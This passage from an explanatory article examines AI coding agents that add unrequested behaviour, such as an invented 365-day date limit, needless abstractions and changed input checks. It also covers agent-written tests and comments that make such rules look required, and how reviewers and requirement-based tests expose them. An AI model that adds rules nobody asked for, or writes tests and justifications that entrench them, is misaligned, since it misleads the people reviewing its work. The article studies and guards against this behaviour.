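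He and colleagues also estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines of code added the following month by 64.5%. The coefficient in their results, −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, implies a drop of only 39%, since 2 to the power of −0.718 is about 0.61. By either figure, a 41.6% rise in complexity is too small to cancel Cursor's initial boost. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

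The settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and some comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The data end in August 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which examines code from five agents that was accepted into projects, finds that the agents differ more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and maintenance. An average for one tool in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to another tool.

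### The same follow-up task on two versions of the code

A high complexity score matters only if the code is harder to work on later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took problems from four benchmarks of real software projects and deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each problem. A model rewrote these functions from a description. If the rewritten code passed the project's existing tests but did not already solve the problem, the same model tried to solve the problem twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human original. Any consistent difference in success must come from the starting code.

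These are the results on the two benchmarks with the most tasks:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, human code | SWE-bench Verified, agent code | SWE-Bench Pro, human code | SWE-Bench Pro, agent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 61.6% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.7% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7% | 68.7% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

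Across all four benchmarks, the models did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Each model attempted each task only once per version, so some of the differences are noise. Exactly one of the two attempts succeeded in 454 cases, and in 35.7% of those the successful attempt was on agent code.

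Patel and colleagues then tested what distinguished the cases in which only the attempt on human code succeeded. Differences in complexity and length between the two starting versions had no detectable effect. If the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). This would raise odds of 60 to 40 to about 73 to 27.

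This fits the abstract of *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, which describes an experiment with the same design and models. The abstract reports drops of 1 to 13 points, and larger increases in complexity and length when agents built on agent code. The agents' code can be more complex without that complexity causing the next task to fail.

Patel and colleagues describe an invented rule that spread from one task to the next. An agent rewriting part of a web interface marked a menu option as disabled under certain conditions, which the human version did not do. The existing tests did not catch this. In the follow-up task, the agent kept the rule and also applied it to a new option. Clicking no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine follow-up tests failed. In another example, the agent left out a check that the human version had, so the changes to input checks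 include missed requirements as well as invented ones.

Changed checks explain only part of the gap. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, examined 262 cases in which the agent's version differed from the human one and only the attempt on human code succeeded. It judged that the difference remained after the follow-up task in 85.9% of them but had caused the failure in only 20.6%. Some of those failures may also be due more to the tests than to the code, because the developers wrote the follow-up tests for the human version, and SWE-Bench Pro in particular has tests that enforce details nobody specified.

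### Extra code or ordinary mistakes

The existing tests did not catch the changed checks, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from undetected errors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* separates harm from these errors from other harm using BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never learns the results.

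Ten models completed an average of 51% of the chains. A chain counted as complete if the final program passed all the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most, at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the fewest, at 39.2%.

To find the cause, the researchers gave the models the same later requests on different foundations. One was the developers' own code. Another was the model's code from 4, 9 or 14 earlier requests, all of which had passed their tests, with retries where necessary. These are the first two columns of figures. The other columns come from the unsupervised chains and are grouped by how many earlier requests were still failing their tests:

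| Model | Developers' code | Own verified code | No earlier failures | One earlier failure | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 66.5% |

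On average, the models did only one point worse on verified code than on the developers' code. The gap did not clearly widen between 4 and 14 requests, although it should have if needless complexity were accumulating and getting in the way. Unnoticed mistakes did far more damage. Some of the decline across the table occurs because hard requests tend to come together. A control experiment allowed for this by starting the model from the developers' code at the same point in the chain, and requests that followed a mistake then failed 9 to 19 points less often.

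Repairs give further evidence that mistakes are to blame. When the researchers told a model only that verification had failed, it fixed a third to a half of its mistakes in one attempt. After a successful repair, the model was no more likely to fail the next request than when the code had been right from the start, even though it had written the repaired program itself.

Verified code can still contain needless classes and invented rules that no test checks. The one-point average therefore estimates how much the two together reduce the chance that the next request succeeds. It may be too low for larger projects. Half of the projects started with no more than 424 lines of code, and each model failed to produce verified code for 40 to 64 of the 140, which drop out of the comparison. Patel and colleagues may have found larger losses because their projects were bigger or their models were older.

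The unsupervised chains do not rule out invented rules as a source of mistakes either. For nearly all the models, the most common failure was breaking behaviour that the request had not touched. Either an unrequested change or a plain bug could cause this, and the published categories do not separate the two.

### Whether agents make complexity cheap

Some programmers argue that these measures describe a problem that is going away. Complicated code is a problem, they say, mainly because people have to understand it before they can change it, whereas an agent can read a 240-line function in seconds. If the same logic appears in five places, the agent can update all five. If a component becomes too tangled, the agent can write a new one, so complexity need not build up for years. He and colleagues concede part of this, noting that complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may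 not suit code that machines write and check.

The follow-up experiments support the part of the argument about reading. Neither SlopCodeBench nor the experiment by Patel and colleagues found that complexity scores predict whether an agent's next task will succeed. But reading costs money, and in SlopCodeBench the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last.

Replacing code is riskier. Patel and colleagues' first step in effect tested replacement on a small scale, by having agents rewrite existing functions from a description. The new versions passed the existing tests, but later tasks failed more often on the rewritten code, in part because the rewriting had changed input checks and error handling. To replace a component safely, an agent has to know which of its behaviours somebody needs. An invented rule such as the 365-day limit makes this harder, because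 a faithful rewrite will preserve it along with everything else.

Duplicated code causes trouble when the copies differ. In CCMenu, the agent rewrote the code for building web addresses in several places instead of calling the existing functions, and often left out a feature that developers use for testing. Updating every copy later would not restore the feature unless somebody noticed it was missing.

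The argument also assumes that agents will do the later work. None of these experiments had people continue from an agent's code. Patel and colleagues considered such an experiment, but it would have required recruiting many developers. A person who has to approve a change still needs to read it, even if an agent could read it at little cost.

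## How a human reviewer traces code back to the request

Many teams have a second person read each patch before adding it to the program, a step called code review. A reviewer who asks only whether the code works and is easy to read will approve the 365-day limit, because it does what its error message describes. To catch the limit, the reviewer also has to ask where it came from.

The following procedure does this one behaviour at a time:

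1. Read the request and write down what the patch should do.
2. Open the patch and list each new behaviour in words that the person who made the request would understand. Include anything that the program no longer does.
3. Look for a source for each behaviour in the request, in the code that calls the changed code, in the documentation, and in any law or contract that applies.
4. Mark each behaviour as supported, unsupported or unknown.
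5. Ask the patch's author about the unknown ones.
6. Remove the unsupported ones, or replace them with something simpler.

"Supported" means the reviewer can point to the source. "Unsupported" means the reviewer has looked where a source should be and found nothing, or found evidence against the rule. "Unknown" is for behaviours whose source could easily be somewhere the reviewer can't look, such as the owner's memory.

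Suppose that the reviewer of the `--since` patch has searched the shop's program. It prints dates in the form 2026-03-01, its other commands reject bad input, and it has no other filters. The database still holds orders from 2021. The trace then looks like this:

| What the patch does | Source | Mark | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists orders placed on or after the date | The request | Supported | Keep |
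| Reads dates in the form 2026-03-01 | The option needs some format, and the program already prints this one | Supported | Keep |
| Stops with an error on 2026-13-01 | The purpose of the option, and the way other commands treat bad input | Supported | Keep |
| Rejects dates more than 365 days in the past | None, and the database holds older orders | Unsupported | Remove |
| Also reads 31/12/2025 and 31.12.2025 | None in the program, but the staff may use these formats elsewhere | Unknown | Ask |
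| Filters through a new abstract class | None, since there is only one filter | Unsupported | Replace with the two-line filter |

The reviewer can also check the likely justification for the limit, which is that it prevents very long printouts. A clerk who leaves the option out still gets every order the shop has ever taken, so the limit blocks a list shorter than the one the program prints by default.

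The agent's patch may also contain a test for the limit and a sentence about it in the manual. Neither counts as a source, because a source has to exist independently of the patch, and the agent wrote both along with the limit. Likewise, a reviewer of Lillich's Greenhouse project should not have stopped at the approved ticket, because the agent had proposed that too.

If the owner replies that the staff copy dates with slashes from a spreadsheet, that format becomes a supported requirement, and somebody should write it down. The format with dots can go. If nobody knows whether a new behaviour is needed, it is usually safer to leave it out, because no one depends on it yet and the shop can add it when someone asks. If a patch deletes an old behaviour that nobody can explain, it is usually safer to keep that behaviour, because a person or program may have relied on it for years.

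Some behaviours are hard to list because they don't appear in any line of the patch. When an agent filters `active_orders` instead of `orders`, the patch contains nothing about cancelled orders. The reviewer would have to look up how the program builds that list, or run the command on a shop with a cancelled order. The notes from the first step help the reviewer find these behaviours, as well as missed requirements. If the owner had asked for the option to work in exports, that item would be in the notes but have no matching row in the table.

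### Reading the request first

A reviewer who opens the patch before working out what the option should do will see a 365-day limit and is likely to ask about its details, such as whether a date exactly 365 days old should pass or whether the error message is clear. Someone who has just written "list orders on or after a date" is more likely to wonder why there is a limit at all.

A patch's description can also make an invented requirement look like part of the request. If it reads "adds a `--since` option with a one-year range", the one-year limit sounds like part of the task. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects and found that their pull request descriptions grew by 76.8% after they began working with agents, so reviewers have more of this text to read. A longer description may explain a change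 better, but it describes what the patch does, which may differ from what somebody asked for.

Many reviewers also begin with a model's explanation. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. An explanation helps a reviewer navigate a large patch, but it is safer to read the request first and to give the model the request along with the patch.

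### Comments that give a reason

Suppose the code for the extra date formats carries the comment "required for compatibility". The comment alone doesn't show that the requirement exists. To check it, the reviewer needs to know what the code must be compatible with. The answer has to be something another person can look up, such as an older version of the program, a file that uses the format, or a customer's system. The reviewer can then open the file or search the project's history.

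A reviewer can't tell from a comment's tone whether the request called for the code, because a model can write "required" as easily as "possibly useful". Most of the unfounded code that Dasu and colleagues collected came with no caveat. Comments by human programmers can be wrong too, but the project's records usually show who added an old comment and when, and often link it to a discussion of the problem the code solved. A new comment that arrives in the same patch as the code has no such history.

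The author's reply needs the same care, because an author who did not write the code may pass the question to the agent and paste back its answer. Lillich's agent explained why its design had gone wrong, and it could probably have defended the design just as fluently. "Which file uses this format?" is therefore a better question than "Why is this here?", because the reviewer can check whether the file exists.

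### Signs that deserve a question

Looking for the source of every line takes time, and some kinds of code are more likely than others to lack one. Each of the signs below also appears in code that is right:

| Sign | Reason to ask | A case where the code is right |
|---|---|---|
| A limit with a specific number | Somebody chose the number and should know what it is based on | A courier's website refuses more than 100 parcels per request, so the program sends them in batches of 100 |
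| A fallback that hides an error | The rest of the program may treat a made-up value as a real one | The order list shows "unknown" when the courier's website is down, which nobody will mistake for a delivery date |
| Compatibility code with no older version | A new option has no old users | The option is new, but orders saved years ago store their dates in another form |
| An option that nobody sets | Only the default behaviour is ever in use | A nightly job on the shop's server sets the option, and its settings are outside the project |
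| An abstraction with one use | Readers must learn a general structure to follow a single case | The tests contain the other use, a pretend payment service that charges no real cards |
| A file outside the task | The change may break something that nobody thinks to check | The task changes what a shared function needs, so every file that calls the function must change too |

A reviewer who looks only at the patch could not know about any of the examples in the last column. The courier's rule is in the courier's documentation, the old orders are in the database, and the nightly job is on a server. A sign is therefore a reason to ask, and a reviewer who rejects code because of the sign alone may reject code that is needed.

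Security checks are especially easy to misjudge. Suppose the shop's program shows the refund command only to managers, and the function that pays the refund checks again that the user is a manager. The second check matters if a clerk can reach the function another way, such as through a script that skips the menu. But it looks like a duplicate, and tests that include only managers will pass without it. Before removing it, a reviewer should find out whether anyone can reach the function without passing the first check. If nobody knows, the second check should stay, because it is only two lines long and removing it could lose the shop money.

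An author who defends a check as a security measure should be able to describe the misuse it prevents. If the agent claimed that the 365-day limit stops people from overloading the program with huge lists, the reviewer could again point to the unrestricted `orders list` command, which already lets them request such lists.

Code with old callers raises a similar problem. If only the shop uses a program, a reviewer can find nearly everything that sets an option by searching the project and its server. A search can't do this for a published library, because strangers may have built programs on it. An option that nothing in the project sets may still be one that a customer depends on. A reviewer can check whether the option was in an earlier release. If it first appears in the current patch, no outside caller can be using it.

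A quick scan for these six signs cannot replace the list of behaviours either. The patch that uses `active_orders` shows none of them. Short patches also need the list, because some of the smallest over-edited repairs in the study by Zhu and colleagues changed what a function does.

A reviewer also can't tell from the patch alone whether new code duplicates existing code. A new function may look clean and necessary even though the program already has one that does the same job. The reviewer has to search the rest of the program for it or know the program well enough to remember it.

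### Whether reviewers notice duplicated code

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what the function does, so that two functions with the same purpose but different wording get similar lists. They then compared every new function with every function already in the project. The score of a pull request is the highest similarity they found:

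score = the maximum of sim(*f*, *g*) over all new functions *f* and all existing functions *g*.

If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches in the project have similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its score is 0.7. The average score was 0.287 for pull requests by agents and 0.153 for those by humans.

This suggests that agents more often rewrite something the project already has. But the score is a maximum, so a pull request with many new functions tends to score higher even if each function is no more repetitive. An average of 0.287 is far from a perfect match and doesn't show how many functions were real duplicates. The result also comes from a single project.

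Huang and colleagues also looked at how reviewers reacted, using 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. A program sorted the reviewers' comments by emotion. Most comments were neutral, on both agents' and humans' pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human ones, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so they miss the duplication.

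That conclusion goes beyond the data. A reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed, and people may be less inclined to get angry at a program than at a colleague. The emotion classifier was built for general English and may misread technical discussion. To find out whether reviewers overlook duplicates, someone would have to check whether any comments on the highest-scoring pull requests mention the existing function.

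### How much reviewing people do

Tracing a patch takes time, and the best evidence on how much time reviewers have comes from a company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

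By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines. The company handled the extra work mostly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
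| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Reviewers approved the rest without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. This looks more like a shortage of time than careful tracing that found a source for every behaviour, though a silent approval can follow either.

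Reviewers checked the AI-written code at least as closely as other code. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The labeled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The company chose which pull requests to label, so the labeled ones may also have differed in other ways.

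*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects. Discussions were 11.8% longer on average when people reviewed code by agents, but reviews of human-written code had a higher initial rate of related code changes. Reviewers of AI-written code may be asking more questions and accepting the answers. If they were often having unrequested code removed, there would probably be more revisions. This is a guess, since other differences between the two kinds of code could produce the same pattern.

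A much larger study did find more revision. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies that pay for Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A reviewer would ask for a revision after finding an invented rule, a bug or an unclear name, and the records don't distinguish between these reasons.

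Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives figures from a November update of the paper, which covers 655 companies. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%, while the number of reported bugs did not change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had argued in an essay that most teams approve the flood of code without much thought, but he withdrew the claim after reading the update. He still suspects that companies that pay to measure their engineering are more disciplined than most.

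The update also reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. That familiarity helps with tracing, because such a reviewer is more likely to know about the nightly job or the courier's rule. The need for familiarity also limits how quickly a company can add reviewers.

Both company studies found that reviewers commented more on individual changes when the code came from AI tools, but the studies differ on how review changed overall. At the company with the output target, reviewers commented on a much smaller share of all changes, and nearly a third of the changes had no human review. That company was pushing unusually hard to merge more, so its results are probably a poor guide to the average firm.

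AI tools may not be the cause of less thorough reviews. Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers began working with agents, but the same happened in projects without agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects by 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of ordinary pull requests had a human review, and the rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

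### What the field studies leave open

None of these studies tests whether tracing works. They count comments, approvals and days, and the outcomes they track would miss most invented requirements. The study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge. Both measures could miss the 365-day limit, which would cause no trouble until a clerk needed an older order. Even then, the shop might take it for a deliberate rule.

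Few teams seem to follow a fixed procedure for reviewing AI-generated code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Only 14% said their organization had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

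The evidence on patch size is also indirect. The three developers compared pairs of repairs for Zhu and colleagues and nearly always found the smaller edit easier to review, but they did not have to find a hidden fault in it. A smaller patch has fewer behaviours to list, so it should take less time to trace, but reviewers may not catch more invented rules as a result.

An experiment could settle both points. Two groups of reviewers would get the same patches, some with a planted rule, such as the 365-day limit, and others with a rule that looks odd but has a real source, such as the courier's limit of 100 parcels. One group would review as usual and the other would fill in a table like the one above. The researchers would count how many planted rules each group caught, how many real ones it wrongly rejected, and how long it took. The experiment needs the real rules because reviewers who had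 merely become suspicious of everything would also catch every planted rule.

Until someone runs such a test, the main practical objection to tracing is the time it takes. Reviewers whose workload has doubled are unlikely to search a database and a server for every patch. Teams can have the author do part of the work by submitting the table with the patch. An agent filling in the table might name a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the rule. But a reviewer can open a named file in a minute, while proving that no source exists anywhere could take all day.

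## How tests expose an invented rule, and how they can protect one

If every test of the `--since` option uses a recent date, the agent's patch passes despite its 365-day limit. Such tests can be correct, but they don't check how the program handles other dates.

### A test that makes the limit look required

The agent may also have written a test of its own. In this one, `run` stands for a function that runs the shop's program:

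```python
def test_since_rejects_dates_older_than_a_year():
    old = date.today() - timedelta(days=366)
    result = run("orders", "list", "--since", str(old))
    assert result.error == "Date must be within the last 365 days"
```

This test passes on the agent's patch and fails on the correct three-line patch. If a colleague later deletes the limit, the test will fail, and it will look as if the colleague has broken something.

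Such tests are easy to produce, because many test generators take the expected result from the code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this protects a fault. They took 145 pull requests to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests protected the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% caught the fault.

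The usual procedure makes this imbalance worse. The model runs each test and revises it until it passes, and most tools discard a test that keeps failing. This would remove any test that failed because it had found a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the tests that caught a fault only because they kept the failing ones.

Like the test for the 365-day limit, between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests required the program to raise an exception. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call failed, and the model wrote a test requiring that failure.

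Most of these tests also last. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through later pull requests, typically for four to nine months, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The planted faults were tiny changes, such as a reversed comparison, so the figures may differ for rules that a model adds deliberately. A model that has just added a limit might be even more likely to write a test for it.

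### Writing tests from the request

Taking the expected results from the request avoids this problem. The tester can work in four steps:

1. Split the request into clauses, which are the smallest parts that a test can check separately.
2. Write at least one test for each clause, and quote the clause in the test.
3. Choose inputs from the whole range that the clause allows, including the extremes.
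4. Work out the expected result from the clause, without running the program.

The owner asked for orders placed on or after a date, which leads to these tests:

| Clause | Order in the database | Date given to `--since` | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" a date | Placed on 1 March 2026 | 2026-03-01 | Listed |
| "or after" a date | Placed on 2 March 2026 | 2026-03-01 | Listed |
| "on or after", so not before | Placed on 28 February 2026 | 2026-03-01 | Not listed |
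| "a date", with no limit | Placed 400 days ago | The date 400 days ago | Listed |

The agent's patch fails the last test because it rejects the date. The tester can write this test without suspecting a limit, since the third step already suggests trying the oldest orders. The request also makes no exception for cancelled orders, so the test data should include one to expose a patch that filters `active_orders` instead of `orders`.

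A test may also cite an implicit requirement. For example, the test that `--since 2026-13-01` produces an error can cite the shop's other commands, which reject bad input. A test with no source to cite may enforce a rule the tester invented, much like the benchmark tests that check unstated details.

The tester can still read the code to find useful inputs, as long as the expected result comes from the request. For example, someone who sees the number 365 in the patch will think of trying 366 days.

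Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote with and without seeing the code. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks from five models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tests that the models wrote from the task description in a fresh conversation caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote in the conversation that contained the faulty code.

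Giving a model the description and the code together worked hardly better than giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not remove the disadvantage. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, yet they caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tests' expected results, which they did not examine directly. The advantage also held on one benchmark with vaguer descriptions, which is encouraging because real requests are often vague.

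If nobody kept the request, a team might ask a model to describe what the code should do and then write tests from the description. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tried this on 318 Java methods with real bugs, using 11 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. These are the average shares of tests that enforced or caught a bug:

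| What the model saw when writing tests | Enforced the bug | Caught the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The faulty code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Only a description written after a search for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Descriptions helped mainly when they replaced the code, but a description written from the code can repeat its faults. Zhao and colleagues inspected descriptions that two models wrote after searching for mistakes. The bug was still present in 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's. The 365-day limit would probably end up in the description more often than an ordinary bug, because it doesn't look like a mistake.

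The model can also add rules when it searches for mistakes. It was instructed to look for missing safeguards, such as checks for empty values. In one case, it wrote that a tooltip with no text would have an empty title, although the code it was describing had no such rule. The share of tests that failed on both the faulty and the corrected code rose from about 16% to 18%. Not all of these tests check for an invented requirement, since a test can also fail because of an ordinary mistake.

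### What the request's tests never run

The program passes every test in the table despite its extra date formats, because accepting 31/12/2025 doesn't stop it from accepting 2025-12-31. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains how aviation developers find such code. They derive their tests only from the requirements, then measure code coverage, which is the code that runs during the tests. Code that the tests never run may point to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) adds that the requirement may be too vague, or the code may be impossible to reach.

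In the shop's program, the lines that parse dates written as 31/12/2025 or 31.12.2025 would never run, so a reviewer would know to ask about them. But teams often treat unexecuted lines as a gap to fill with more tests. If they leave that to a model, it will read the code and write a test requiring the program to accept 31/12/2025. Coverage will go up, and the reviewer will no longer see unexecuted lines to ask about. The generator that Charoosaei and colleagues studied worked this way, targeting lines that the existing tests had not run.

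Linking tests to requirements can help reviewers spot invented rules. In *ReqToCode* (2026), each test carries a marker such as `verifiesRequirement(SWR_101)`, and a program can list the requirements that have no test. A reviewer can also look for tests that have no marker. The marker shows only which requirement the test's author had in mind, so someone still has to check that SWR_101 calls for what the test enforces.

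### Deleting a suspect branch

Coverage cannot reveal the needless filter class, because its lines run whenever anyone uses the option. The reviewer can instead take the suspect code out and see whether any test written from the request notices:

1. Set aside the tests that arrived with the suspect code.
2. Delete the code, or replace it with the simplest version that keeps the program working.
3. Rerun the tests written from the request.
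4. If a test newly fails, read the clause that it cites. If none does, look for a source outside the tests.

Without the first step, the agent's own test would fail as soon as the reviewer deleted the limit, and the limit would appear to have support. With that test out of the way, the results are:

| Code removed from the agent's patch | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The 365-day check | The 400-day test now passes | The check contradicted the request |
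| The two extra date formats | All results stay the same | No test supports the formats, so ask the owner |
| The filter class, replaced with a two-line filter | All results stay the same | No tested behaviour depends on the class |
| The check for mistyped dates | The test with 2026-13-01 fails | The check serves an implicit requirement |

If removing a piece of code changes no test results, those tests give no reason to keep it, but somebody may still need it. The tests may not include an input for which the code matters. For example, the second manager check on refunds would seem unnecessary if no test ran the command as a clerk.

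In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) tested how often this happens in 11 open-source Java projects. At each branch, where a program chooses between two paths, they forced the program to take the other path and reran the tests that reached that branch. Forcing the shop's program to treat every date as recent enough would have the same effect as deleting the 365-day check.

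For 18% of the branch outcomes that the tests covered, the change made no test fail. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of these cases closely. In about half, the tests needed a new input to detect the change, and in about a third, the change had no effect on the program's results. The sample is small, but it suggests that when such a change makes no test fail, the branch is more often poorly tested than useless. The trimming experiment by Luo and colleagues is consistent with this, because an untrained model that cut seemingly unnecessary code also removed parts of working fixes.

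Formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that code meets its specification, has a similar check. Tomb and Joshi, two researchers at Amazon, describe a measure that counts code as uncovered if someone could replace it with anything without making the proof fail. They use it to find gaps in the specification. A surviving branch in the shop's program may also reveal a rule missing from the written request, or it may be a rule that the code shouldn't have, and rerunning the same tests can't show which.

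### Comparing independent solutions

Another way to find an invented rule is to have a model solve the same task several times. If only some of the solutions contain the rule, they will behave differently from the rest. For the `--since` option, the procedure would be:

1. Send the owner's request to the model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation with a fresh copy of the program.
2. Generate many inputs, such as recent dates, old dates and dates in other formats.
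3. Run all ten versions on each input and compare what they print.
4. For each disagreement, look for a clause that settles it. If there is one, correct the versions that break it. If there isn't, ask the owner.

Suppose two of the ten versions have the 365-day limit. Given a date from 400 days ago, those two print an error and the other eight print a list. The eight are right, because the request's words "on or after a date" set no limit. The request doesn't specify a date format, so if four versions accept 31/12/2025 and six reject it, the comparison has revealed a choice that the owner left open. The comparison can't reveal the filter class, because the class doesn't affect the output.

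Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this idea into a measurement. The incoherence *I* of a model on a task is the probability that two of its programs, chosen independently, give different outputs for a randomly chosen input. The error *E* is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. If two programs disagree about an input, at least one of them must be wrong. Each is wrong with probability *E*, so the probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed *E* + *E*. Therefore

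*I* ≤ 2*E*, or equivalently *E* ≥ *I*/2.

Anyone can estimate *I* by running the programs, without knowing the right answers, and half of it is a lower bound on the error. Suppose a fifth of the dates that the shop tries are more than a year old, and the limit is the only difference between the ten versions. If two versions have the limit, a randomly chosen version has it with probability 0.2, so the error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two random choices differ in whether they have the limit with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the incoherence is 0.32 × 0.2 = 6.4%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

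| Versions with the limit | Incoherence | Lower bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 5 of 10 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 9 of 10 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The last row shows the main weakness of comparison. When every version contains the same invention, they all agree, so the incoherence is zero even though the error is at its highest. Fresh conversations prevent one solution from copying another, but the model has the same training and habits in each. Using several models may help less than hoped, since Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five models in that study produced.

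Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on HumanEval and a similar set of short Python tasks called MBPP. They collected ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks on which a model made errors, its programs disagreed on 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval. When all the programs for a task agreed, the average error was lower, but still about 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

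Using more programs per task detects more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty cases, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. Going from ten to fifty raised the cost of the whole experiment from about $9 to $44. More varied programs also helped. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%.

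Valentin and colleagues say that their measure never raises a false alarm. That follows from their assumption that each input has exactly one correct output. The assumption suits programming exercises but not the owner's request, which allows a program either to read or to reject 31/12/2025. A disagreement over that date can be harmless, but it is still useful because it shows the owner which choices the model made.

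### Comparing the old program with the new one

A team can also compare a program before and after a patch. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests to find differences between the two versions, then uses the pull request's title, description and discussion to decide whether each difference was intended. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) takes a similar approach. If the agent's patch made the ordinary `orders list` command leave out cancelled orders, this kind of comparison could expose the change.

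This works less well for the 365-day limit. The old program has no `--since` option to compare with, and if the agent's own description mentions "a one-year range", the tool will treat the limit as intended. The tool should also get the owner's original request.

### Stating properties that must always hold

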